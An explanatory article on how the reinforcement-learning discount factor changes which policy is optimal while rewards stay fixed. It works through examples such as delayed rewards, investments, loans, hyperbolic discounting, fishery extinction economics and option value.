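# How the discount factor changes which behaviour is optimal when the reward stays the same

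## What is a discount factor, and how can it change the best action without changing the reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience how to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action, such as +1 for winning a game or −1 for every second a robot spends in a maze. Most choices affect rewards that arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to compare them. The usual way is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a fixed number between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. This number is called the discount factor and is written γ (gamma). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

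The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, so it affects which action is best. Two agents in the same environment, with the same rewards but different values of γ, can do opposite things without either making a mistake.

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function, which gives the reward for each move. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) defines an MDP by these four parts. The discount factor enters only afterwards, in the definition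 of what the agent maximises, so it is not part of the MDP itself.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. An agent that follows a policy receives a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, meaning the return averaged over any randomness in the environment. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and if there are several, they all give the same values.

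Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the discount factor γ two roles. First, it keeps the return finite. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted total, but if γ is below 1 its discounted return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Second, it puts more weight on early rewards. In Murphy's example, where γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the return is 0.86 if the agent gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 1 delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, which is workable only if the sum stays finite, for instance because every episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends. By convention, an episode ends in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every later reward is zero.

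Optimal values satisfy a short equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Where each action leads to one definite next state s′, it reads

V(s) = max over actions of [ r + γV(s′) ].

The best value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of this step's reward plus the discount factor times V(s′), the value of the next state. If chance affects the move, the average of V(s′) over the possible next states replaces V(s′). An optimal policy picks, in each state, an action that attains this maximum.

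Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end, where the lower exit gives a reward of 1 and the upper exit gives nothing. From the middle cell, going down brings the reward on the second step, for a return of γ. Going up first and then turning back brings it on the fourth, for a return of γ³. At γ = 0.9, these returns are 0.9 and 0.729. The two moves tie at γ = 0, where both are worth 0, and at γ = 1, where both are worth 1. For every γ in between, going down is better. In this example, γ changes how much the choice matters but never makes going up better than going down.

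The reward function specifies the rewards in a task, and the discount factor, γ, sets how much a delay reduces their value. The optimal policy depends on both and on the transition probabilities, so it cannot be determined from the reward function alone. When a change of behaviour is "independent of the task reward", every reward has stayed the same and only γ has changed.

How one should interpret such a change depends on where γ comes from. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, separate two cases. Sometimes γ describes something in the environment, such as inflation reducing the value of money or a machine having a fixed chance of failing at each step. In other tasks the environment has no discounting, and the designer introduces γ as part of the solution method, often just to keep the sums finite. They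 call this second kind artificial. If γ records a real failure rate, two agents with different γ are in different environments, so it is unsurprising that they should act differently. An artificial γ is more awkward, because the environment is the same for both agents and a setting that the designer may have picked for mathematical convenience has changed the best action. Murphy also treats γ as the designer's choice, like the reward function, and says it has to reflect the behaviour the designer wants.

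### The smallest reversal

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues open with a simple example in which an agent chooses once between two branches. The first branch gives a reward of 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, forever (0, 1, 1, 1, …). The second gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on every later step (1, 0, 0, 0, …).

The second stream is worth 1 whatever γ is, because its only reward arrives immediately. The first is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ times the infinite sum above, or γ/(1−γ). The two are equal when γ = 1 − γ, so γ = 1/2.

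| γ | Worth of 0, 1, 1, 1, … | Worth of 1, 0, 0, 0, … | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | the single 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 | the single 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | the endless stream |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | the endless stream |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | the endless stream |

An indifference point is a value of γ at which two policies are equally good, so the optimal policy can change there. Here it is γ = 1/2, where the weights on all the later steps, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, add up to 1, the weight on the present step. When γ is lower, the later steps together have less weight than the present one. An agent with γ = 0.4 therefore does best by taking the single reward of 1, because the endless income it gives up has a discounted value of only about 0.67.

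The discount factor can also change the best action when both options continue forever, as in a textbook exercise solved in *mdp ex 3 22* (2019). From the top state, the agent can go left, around a two-step loop with rewards of 1 and then 0, or right, around a two-step loop with rewards of 0 and then 2. Both loops return to the top, where the agent chooses again. Always going left is worth 1/(1−γ²) and always going right is worth 2γ/(1−γ²), so the best choice again changes at γ = 1/2. At γ = 0.9, the values are about 5.3 and 9.5, so going right is better. When γ is below 1/2, going left is better on every lap, even though the right loop gives twice the reward, because the larger reward comes one step later.

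The indifference point of γ = 1/2 depends on the rewards at the fork. Raising only the immediate reward from 1 to 9 moves it to γ = 0.9. Larger problems can have several indifference points, but a finite MDP always has finitely many, a well-known result that Feinberg and He (2026) restate in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*.

Rescaling the rewards, by contrast, never changes the optimal policy. If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, every return grows or shrinks by that same factor, and the ranking of policies stays put. Paying 100 in place of 1 on both branches of the fork leaves the turning point at 1/2. So a designer cannot make a short-sighted agent take the longer view by paying it more across the board. (Adding the same constant to every reward is a different operation, and where episodes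 can end it may well change which policy is optimal.)

### Discounting as a charge on the value ahead

A small piece of algebra makes it easier to see which way discounting will push in a given task. Write V′ for the value of the next state, V(s′). Adding V′ to the bracket in the Bellman equation and taking it away again gives

r + γV′ = r + V′ − (1−γ)V′.

The first two terms on the right are the reward for this step and the undiscounted value of the next state. The last term subtracts a fraction 1−γ of that value for the one-step delay. With γ = 0.9, this reduces the total by 5 if the next state is worth 50. If the next state is worth −50, the term subtracts −5, which raises the total by 5, so the agent is better off when the bad future is one step further away.

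At the fork, the state at the start of the endless stream has V′ = 1/(1−γ), so the loss from starting the stream one step late, (1−γ)V′, is 1 for every γ. This equals one step's reward from the stream. In general, (1−γ)V′ is the constant reward per step that would be worth V′ if it continued forever. V′ itself depends on γ, and at the fork it rises from 1.67 at γ = 0.4 to 10 at γ = 0.9. The formula therefore gives the loss from a one-step delay at a particular γ, and finding the effect of changing γ requires recalculating V′.

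Discounting can be understood more concretely as a chance that the process ends early. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that maximising a discounted sum is equivalent to maximising an undiscounted sum when the process has a probability 1−γ at every step of entering an absorbing state with zero reward. The value lost to discounting is then the expected loss from ending early. γ also implies a typical lifetime of about 1/(1−γ) steps. In Murphy's example, an agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 has a lifetime of about two seconds. The chance of an early ending lowers the expected total for an agent whose future holds mostly rewards, but raises it for one whose future holds mostly penalties, because zero is better than a negative total.

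Discounting can make it best to hurry in some tasks and to delay in others. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent is about to collect a reward of 10. Waiting one step first lowers the reward's discounted value to 9, so the agent should collect it immediately. If the agent instead faces an unavoidable penalty of 10, waiting one step changes the discounted value from −10 to −9, so it should wait for as long as the rules allow. At γ = 1, waiting would make no difference in either case.

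When a task contains both a goal and a danger, a low γ can make an agent take a longer, safer route, although a low γ is commonly thought to make agents rush. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, computed optimal routes directly from the rules of a grid in which the start and the goal lie on the bottom row with a stretch of cliff between them. After each move, wind has a small chance of pushing the agent downwards. A fall brings a large penalty and sends the agent back to the start. At γ = 0.5 the best route stays well away from the cliff, and as γ rises towards 0.99 it becomes steadily shorter and riskier. Heavy discounting reduces the value of reaching the distant goal much more than it reduces the penalty for a fall, which could come within a step or two, so avoiding the fall matters more than arriving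 soon.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the choice of γ made almost no difference to how quickly agents learned this task. In Dewanto and Gallagher's experiments with Q-learning, a method that estimates the worth of each action from experience, a higher γ slowed learning, while a lower one led to policies that earned less per step in the long run. So the effect of γ on learning seems to vary from task to task. But which policy is optimal doesn't depend on how hard it is to learn, so the reversal at the fork would be the same for an agent that knew every rule and reward from the start.

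## When does an agent take a small reward now instead of a larger one later?

The simplest version of this choice has two rewards and one delay. An agent can take a reward r now, or wait k more steps and take a larger reward R, and nothing else in the task depends on the choice. Taking r is worth r. Waiting is worth γᵏR. The two are equal when γᵏ = r/R, so the indifference point is

γ = (r/R)^(1/k).

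Below this value the agent does best to take the small reward, and above it to wait. (If the quick option succeeds only some of the time, r stands for its average payoff.) With a reward of 1 now against 10 later, the rule gives:

| Extra delay k | Indifference point | Typical lifetime 1/(1−γ) at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.100 | 1.1 steps |
| 10 steps | 0.794 | 4.9 steps |
| 100 steps | 0.977 | 44 steps |
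| 1,000 steps | 0.998 | 435 steps |

Long delays push the indifference point towards 1 because the losses compound. The later reward is ten times as large, so it can lose nine tenths of its value during the wait and still match the early one. That allows a 90% loss per step if the wait is one step, but only about 2.3% of the remaining value per step if the wait is 100 steps. For a long delay of k steps, the gap 1−γ at the indifference point is roughly ln(R/r)/k, so making the delay ten times as long reduces the gap to about a tenth.

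The longest delay an agent will accept grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the later reward and the immediate one, so a larger later reward does little to make waiting worthwhile. With a delay of 100 steps, raising the later reward from 10 to 100 times the immediate one lowers the discount factor at which the agent is indifferent only from 0.977 to 0.955. An agent with γ = 0.9 would wait 100 steps only for a reward about 38,000 times as large as the immediate one. For a reward ten times as large, it would wait at most 21 steps, while an agent with γ = 0.99 would wait at most 229.

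With more than two options, each pair has its own indifference point. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) describe a grid with six targets whose average rewards are 20, 35, 25, 20, 45 and 35 after delays of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 steps. They computed that an agent with γ = 0.8 that considers only average rewards should choose the 35 at step 3. Applying the formula to their rewards shows that the best target is the 20 at step 1 when γ is below about 0.756, the 35 at step 3 when γ is between about 0.756 and 0.959, and the 45 at step 9 when γ is higher. The other targets are never best for γ between 0 and 1, since for each one a closer target has an equal or larger average reward.

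### Two exits in a corridor

In their lecture slides *Discount factor influence to policy estimation analysis*, Kostlivá, Straka and Švarný work through a case where the agent has to travel to its reward. Four cells, A, B, C and D, lie in a row. Leaving through A gives a reward of 10, and leaving through D gives 6. From B or C the agent can move left or right. It always reaches the cell it moves toward, and each move gives a reward of −1.

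The exits fix the values of the end cells at V(A) = 10 and V(D) = 6. In B, the Bellman equation compares

- left, towards A: −1 + 10γ
- right, towards C: −1 + γV(C).

V(C) is always below 10, because an agent in C incurs a penalty for at least one move before it can collect a reward, and no exit gives a reward above 10. Moving left from B is therefore better at every γ above 0. The larger reward is also closer, so an agent in B doesn't have to choose between a larger reward and an earlier one.

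C does present one, since the 6 is one move away and the 10 is two. The agent compares

- right, towards D: −1 + 6γ
- left, towards B: −1 + γV(B) = −1 + γ(−1 + 10γ) = −1 − γ + 10γ².

Right is better when 6γ > −γ + 10γ², which simplifies to 7γ > 10γ². For positive γ, this means γ < 0.7.

| γ | From C, right to the 6 | From C, left to the 10 | From B, left | From B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
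| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 8 | 4.58 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

At γ = 0 all actions tie, because every move costs the same. The change at 0.7 affects only the action in C.

The break-even formula alone would put the change at 6/10 = 0.6, because the 10 arrives one step after the 6. But an agent heading for A gets a reward of −1 for the extra move out of B, at the same step when it could have collected 6 at D. The discounted 10 must therefore be worth 7 to break even, which puts the change at 7/10 = 0.7.

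### When the choice repeats

So far the agent has chosen only once. Many tasks repeat the choice, and a quick reward then has a further advantage because the agent can earn something else in the time it would have spent waiting for the larger one.

Suppose an agent can have either 1 at every step (1, 1, 1, 1, …) or 3 at every second step (0, 3, 0, 3, …). Over each pair of steps, the first option is worth 1 + γ and the second is worth 3γ. These are equal at γ = 1/2, so the first option is better below 1/2 and the second is better above it. For a one-off choice between 1 now and 3 a step later, the threshold is 1/3. The threshold is higher for the repeating choice because an agent that takes 1 now also receives 1 on the next step.

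| γ | Worth of 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Worth of 0, 3, 0, 3, … |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 149.2 |

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) describes a robot that can repeat either a five-step trip to a printer, which gives a reward of 5 at the end, or a ten-step trip to deliver mail, which gives 20. (The text prints the second reward as 10, but the averages and indifference point it reports require 20.) The robot can make two printer trips in the time of one mail trip, so it compares 5 + 5γ⁵ with 20γ⁵, measured from the end of the first printer trip. The two are equal when γ⁵ = 1/3, or γ ≈ 0.803. Repeating the printer trip is optimal below this value, and repeating the mail trip is optimal above it. If the robot made only one trip, the threshold would be γ⁵ = 1/4, or γ ≈ 0.758. Schneckenreither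 gives 0.803 as a correction to an earlier paper's 0.75.

In both examples the winner near γ = 1 is the option with more reward per step: 1.5 against 1 in the first, and 2 against 1 for the robot. The reason is visible in the formula for the stream 0, 3, 0, 3, …, whose worth is

3γ/(1−γ²) = 1.5/(1−γ) − 1.5/(1+γ).

The delayed stream is worth 1.5/(1−γ) − 1.5/(1+γ). The first term is its average reward per step multiplied by 1/(1−γ), and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The second term is the loss from waiting a step before each reward, and it never exceeds 1.5. The steady stream is worth 1/(1−γ), so the delayed stream gains 0.5/(1−γ) from its higher average reward and loses 1.5/(1+γ) from the wait. At γ = 1/2 the gain and the loss are both 1, so the two streams are worth the same. At γ = 0.99 the gain is 50 and the loss is about 0.75, so the delayed stream is worth more.

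Schneckenreither splits the value of a state under any fixed policy into three terms: the long-run reward per step divided by 1−γ, a fixed number that measures how favourably the rewards fall early on, and an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. For optimal values, *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) states that subtracting the best reward per step divided by 1−γ always leaves a finite limit as γ approaches 1. So timing can decide between policies near γ = 1 only when their long-run rewards per step are equal. Schneckenreither's example is a choice between 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, …, which both average 1. The stream that begins with 2 is better at every γ below 1, but as γ approaches 1, its lead approaches 1 while both values grow without limit.

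How close γ must be to 1 depends on the task. Dewanto and Gallagher note that maximising a discounted sum matches maximising reward per step exactly only in the limit as γ approaches 1, so any fixed γ gives an approximation. Schneckenreither cites a proof by Schwartz that for any γ below 1, there is a task in which the discounted agent fails to choose the policy with the best average reward. The break-even formula helps explain this, since a long enough delay moves the indifference point above any such γ. Many studies use a γ of around 0.99, which is more than high enough for the mail robot but too low for a loop whose payoff takes thousands of steps to arrive.

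### Impatience and changing one's mind

An agent with a low γ is impatient, but it doesn't change its plan merely because time has passed. Suppose r arrives t steps from now and R arrives k steps after that. The agent compares γᵗr with γᵗ⁺ᵏR. Dividing both by γᵗ leaves r and γᵏR, the same values it would compare if r were available now. The choice therefore depends on the delay k between the rewards but not on t. An agent that prefers the smaller reward a year in advance will still prefer it when that reward is available immediately.

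People often make choices that no constant discount factor γ can produce. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of someone who would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but who, 30 days later, takes $100 that day over $110 the next. An agent with a constant daily γ above 100/110, or about 0.909, waits in both cases, and an agent with a lower γ takes the $100 in both.

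Hyperbolic discounting produces both. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+κt), where κ (kappa) is a positive number that sets how quickly the weight falls. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) point to evidence from psychology, economics and neuroscience that humans and animals discount this way. Moghimi and colleagues work out that with κ = 1, one more step of delay halves the weight of an immediate reward but multiplies the weight of a reward nine steps away by 10/11. In the dollar example, 10/11 is the ratio of $100 to $110, so a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 per day is indifferent when the $100 is nine days away. The agent plans to wait for the $110 when the $100 is further away than that, and takes the $100 when it is nearer.

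Such an agent lacks time consistency, which Lattimore and Hutter define for agents that can use a separate list of weights at each time step. The lists are time consistent if, in every environment and every situation the agent might reach, the same action is best under the current step's list and the lists from all earlier steps. When a time-consistent agent reaches a situation, it does what it had planned to do there.

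If weights depend only on how far away a reward is, constant-γ discounting is the only time-consistent kind. Lattimore and Hutter, whose more general theorem implies this result, credit it to the economist Robert Strotz, who published it in 1955. Write d(t) for the weight of a reward t steps away. One step later, the same reward is t−1 steps away and has the weight d(t−1). To keep every comparison between future rewards unchanged, the new weights must all be the same multiple of the old ones, so d(t−1) = αd(t) for some fixed α. Each extra step of delay then multiplies the weight by 1/α, which is γ. Weights that depend on the time step at which a reward arrives can also be consistent. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to step 1,000 and ignores later ones never revises its plan, but it has to know the deadline in advance.

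Abandoning a plan partway can leave an agent worse off than never starting it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (+30). It can also go home for a reward of 0, either at the start or after buying. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys. Once it is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home with a total reward of −1. An agent with a constant discount factor γ buys only if γ is above about 0.59, and once at the gym it exercises if γ is above about 0.53, so any such agent that buys also exercises.

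Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which an inconsistent agent never collects a reward. The agent can stop at any time and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one step of waiting, 3/4 after two, and so on. An agent that weighs the current step and the next equally, and ignores the rest, always plans to stop at the next step because the reward there is slightly larger. It makes the same calculation when it gets there, so it never stops. With a constant γ = 0.9, the discounted values of stopping after zero, one, two and three waits are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583. The constant-γ agent therefore waits twice and takes the 3/4, and it still agrees with its original plan at each step.

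Neither impatience nor inconsistency implies the other. An agent with γ = 0.1 is extremely impatient but consistent. A hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.01 per day is patient enough to give half weight to a reward 100 days away, yet it prefers $100 today to $100.50 tomorrow, and prefers the $100.50 if both rewards are moved a year later.

A reversal can also come from a change in γ. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) compare a reward of 100 at step 3 with a reward of 110 at step 4. At the start, an agent with γ = 0.95 values them at 85.7 and 89.6 and plans to wait for the 110. If its γ falls to 0.75 one step later, the values become 56.3 and 46.4, and it switches to the 100. An agent with γ = 0.75 throughout would have chosen the 100 from the start. This reversal requires γ to change during the task, whereas a hyperbolic agent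 reverses even though it applies the same rule at every step.

### Is the short-sighted choice a mistake?

Researchers often call a low-γ agent "myopic", which can suggest poor judgement. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) reports a general view that γ = 0 leads only to sub-optimal behaviour. (A Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for all γ close enough to 1.) Lattimore and Hutter use the term more neutrally when they describe discounting as a way to "adjust the myopia of the agent".

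Whether the short-sighted choice is an error depends on the objective used to judge it. In the corridor at γ = 0.5, an agent in C gets a return of 2 by going for the 6 and 1 by going for the 10, so the 6 is the best choice for the objective it was given. If γ stands for a real 50% chance of breaking down after each step, the designer should want that choice too, because robots that headed for the 10 would earn less on average. But if the robot never breaks down and the designer wants the highest total score, going for the 10 is better because it gives a total of 8, compared with 5 for the 6. In that case, the mistake is setting γ to 0.5, and better planning by the agent would not fix it.

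Schneckenreither argues that the aim in almost all decision problems is to do well over a long period, so standard discounting poorly suits business tasks with a steady flow of profits or costs. This is persuasive for a firm that judges its mail robot by income per step, since γ = 0.8 makes the printer loop optimal and halves that income. But if the robot had a 20% chance of failing for good at each step, the firm should care about the total reward the robot collects before failing, which would average about 3.05 from the printer loop and 3.01 from the mail.

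## When does an agent refuse a cost now that would pay off later?

Many useful actions bring a negative reward before they bring a positive one. For example, a robot uses time and battery charge to drive to a charging station, and a firm pays for a machine before the machine earns money. An agent with a low γ may refuse such an action even when the later rewards add up to far more than the initial loss.

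Suppose an agent can pay a cost C now and receive a benefit b at every step from step d onwards, or do nothing and receive 0. The benefits form an endless stream that starts d steps away, so they are worth γᵈb/(1−γ), and the agent should invest if

γᵈb/(1−γ) > C.

Suppose an agent can accept a cost of 5 now for a benefit of 1 per step from the next step on. It is indifferent when γ/(1−γ) = 5, which gives γ = 5/6, or about 0.833, and it refuses at any lower γ. If the benefits start only at step 10, the indifference point rises to about 0.916.

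| γ | Net worth if benefits start at step 1 | Net worth if benefits start at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | −4.46 |
| 0.9 | 4 | −1.51 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 6.97 |
| 0.99 | 94 | 85.4 |

The timing of the cost also affects the γ an agent needs. If the agent pays the 5 at once and the benefits start at step 5, γ must be above about 0.889. If it pays in five instalments of 1 over steps 0 to 4, it needs only γ⁵ > 1/2, or γ above about 0.871. A limited lifetime makes the investment less attractive. For a machine that pays 1 per step from step 1 and breaks after ten payments, γ must be above about 0.869, compared with 0.833 for one that never breaks. The difference is small because, at γ = 5/6, the payments after the tenth make up only about 16% of the endless stream's value. If the machine breaks after five payments, they add up only to its price, so no agent with γ below 1 should buy it.

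Being able to invest later doesn't change the agent's decision, because delay shrinks a net loss without turning it into a gain. An agent with γ = 0.8 never makes the first investment in the table, even though investing would make its undiscounted total reward positive from step 6.

Economists usually express the same comparison with a discount rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ). The agent invests if the return exceeds its discount rate. Paying 5 for a perpetual income of 1 per step returns 20% per step, so the agent invests if ρ is below 20%, or equivalently if γ is above 1/1.2 = 5/6.

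### Gains now that cost something later

With the signs reversed, the inequality describes a loan. An agent that can gain G now but will then lose c per step from step d onwards should accept if G is greater than γᵈc/(1−γ). A low γ makes an agent accept small gains that lead to much larger losses, as well as refuse good investments.

Mansour (1999) gives an example in a set of lecture notes. In state S1 the agent has two actions. One pays 10 and leads to state S2, which pays −1 at every step and has no way out. The other pays 5 and leads to S2 only half the time. Otherwise the agent stays in S1 and chooses again. S2 is worth −1/(1−γ), so taking the 10 is worth

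A = 10 − γ/(1−γ).

Write V for the worth of taking the 5 every time. Then V = 5 + γ(V/2) − (γ/2)/(1−γ), which rearranges to

V = A/(2−γ).

If γ < 1, then 2−γ > 1, so dividing A by 2−γ lowers a positive A and raises a negative one. The best action therefore changes at A = 0, where γ/(1−γ) = 10, or γ = 10/11 ≈ 0.909.

| γ | Take the 10 | Take the 5 every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 |
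| 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10/11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −9 | −8.57 |
| 0.99 | −89 | −88.1 |

Mansour lists the optimal values at γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 and notes that the best action changes as γ increases. At γ = 0.9, the action with reward 10 is still slightly better than the one with reward 5, but by γ = 0.95 the action with reward 5 is better.

An agent that keeps taking the 5 stays in S1 for two steps on average, so before the penalties begin it collects an average of 10, the same amount as an agent that takes the 10. It receives the money later, but it also enters S2 one step later on average. As γ approaches 1, the delay in income stops mattering, and the advantage of taking the 5 approaches 1, the size of one avoided penalty.

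A low discount factor can also make an agent put off a single penalty that grows with delay. Suppose an agent must take a penalty of 1 now or 3 in ten steps. The break-even formula for two rewards still applies and gives γ = (1/3)^(1/10), or about 0.896, but with penalties the agent should choose the earlier one if γ is above this value. At γ = 0.9, the later penalty counts as 1.05, so the agent takes the penalty now. At γ = 0.85, it counts as 0.59, so the agent waits.

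An agent with γ = 0.85 will keep deferring the penalty for as long as it can, even if each deferral triples it. After ten deferrals the penalty is 59,049, but it is 100 steps from the start, so its discounted size there is about 0.005. Because γ is constant, the agent is following its original plan, even though its behaviour looks like procrastination.

### Harvesting a stock that grows

An owner of fish, timber or livestock invests by leaving some of the stock alone. Suppose each unit harvested gives a reward of 1, and each unit left in place becomes g units by the next step. A unit left for one step is worth γg, so the owner should leave it only if γg > 1. If the stock grows by 5% per step, g is 1.05 and the owner is indifferent when γ is 1/1.05, or about 0.952. An owner with a lower γ should harvest everything immediately. If growth never slowed, an owner with a higher γ would always do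 better by waiting another step, so there would be no best time to harvest.

Real fish stocks grow more slowly as they approach the limit of what their habitat can support. Fisheries economists often use a curve in which the growth rate falls steadily from r for a very small stock to zero at the carrying capacity. The owner should then leave enough fish in the water that one more would add just enough growth to match the discount rate. If harvesting costs don't depend on the stock and r is 5% per step, the optimal stock shrinks gradually as γ falls, from 40% of capacity at γ = 0.99 to 19% at 0.97, 8% at 0.96 and nothing at 0.952 or below. Leaving 50% would give the largest catch that the owner can repeat forever, which biologists call the maximum sustainable yield.

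The mathematician Colin Clark drew attention to that threshold. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) describes an influential 1962 study of Pacific halibut, which concluded that a private owner would never push a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate. On this view, overfishing came from competition between boats, and private ownership would cure it. Clark disputed that conclusion in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973). In a companion article in *Science*, quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), he warned that an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

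The result holds only if the owner's discount rate exceeds the growth rate of the stock and the last fish still sells for more than it costs to catch. Munro and Sumaila add that Clark's more rigorous version requires a discount rate of more than twice the growth rate. For a stock that grows at 5%, this lowers the threshold for γ from about 0.95 to about 0.91.

Much of the later work concerns the cost of catching the last fish. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, showed that if this cost rises without limit as the stock shrinks, harvesting becomes unprofitable below some stock size, so extinction is not optimal at any discount rate. Rising costs are plausible for fish scattered across an ocean, but less so for species that gather in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, which boats may be able to catch efficiently until none are left. Sinn also noted that many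 species die out once they fall below a minimum viable population. If fishing is still profitable at that level, rising costs will not prevent extinction.

With a minimum viable population, extinction can be optimal even for a patient owner. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proved that it is optimal at any discount rate if the stock starts close enough to the minimum and some fishing below the minimum is profitable. The closer the stock starts to the minimum, the more slowly it grows, so the time needed to rebuild it increases without limit. The delay d in the investment inequality can therefore be so large that γᵈ is close to zero even when γ is near 1.

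Conservation can also be optimal for an impatient owner. Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, let the owner's income in each period depend on the size of the stock as well as on the harvest, for instance because fish are cheaper to catch when there are many of them. They computed the best policy for one such stock at three discount rates:

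| Discount rate | Equivalent γ | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.909 | conserve from every starting stock |
| 45% | 0.690 | harvest small stocks to extinction, conserve larger ones |
| 47% | 0.680 | harvest both small and large stocks to extinction, conserve those in between |

In this example, an extra unit of stock never adds growth of more than about 37%, so under the rule γg > 1, extinction would be optimal at discount rates of both 45% and 47%. Conservation is still worthwhile for some starting stocks because a larger stock brings in more income. Raising the rate from 45% to 47% lowers γ by only 0.01, but it makes extinction optimal for large stocks that the owner would otherwise have kept.

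Researchers still dispute whether Clark's conditions hold in real fisheries. In *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) estimated the most profitable stock in four fisheries, including the slow-growing orange roughy, and found it was above the level of maximum sustainable yield in every one. The University of Washington reports that at the target stocks, boats needed 20 to 30% less effort for the same or a slightly smaller catch. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that the fear of extinction under private ownership was "regrettably, not baseless". In a comment of the same title, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered that extinction "cannot be presumed", even when the discount rate is far above the growth rate.

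The disagreement is mostly about costs. In the model, the catch is proportional to fishing effort raised to a power α, times the stock raised to a power β. According to Munro and Sumaila, Clark's co-authors in the dispute, Clark showed that extinction is never optimal in this model if α + β is greater than 1. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. Grafton and colleagues' own estimates of α and β sum to exactly 1 for one of the four fisheries. So a low γ can make extinction the most profitable policy, but the four fisheries don't show that it often does.

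The form of discounting also matters. Strulik (2017) found that under time-consistent hyperbolic discounting, the owner always ends up at the stock of maximum yield, even if the initial discount rate is high. Hyperbolic discount rates fall over time and eventually drop below any positive growth rate, whereas a constant γ keeps the discount rate fixed.

### Keeping options open

An agent can also accept less reward now to have more choices later. It might take a detour or forgo an immediate reward so that it can still reach states it would otherwise have lost.

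Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give an example from which one can work out what an option is worth. In one state the agent is stuck forever. In another it can either stay or move to one further state and remain there. Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The stuck agent receives 1/2 per step on average. The agent with a choice picks the better of two states, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. The option therefore adds an average of 1/6 per step from the next step on, which is worth

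γ/(6(1−γ)).

This is the investment formula with b = 1/6 and d = 1. The option is worth 0.17 at γ = 0.5, 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. These values are averages over many possible reward functions. An agent with one particular reward function knows which state it prefers, and half the time the second state adds nothing for it.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state in a similar way. They take the best value an agent could achieve from that state, average it over many reward functions, leave out the reward of the state itself and rescale the result to an amount per step. The stuck state has a power of 1/2 and the state with a choice has 2/3, whatever γ is. In this example, γ changes how much immediate reward an agent should give up for the extra power.

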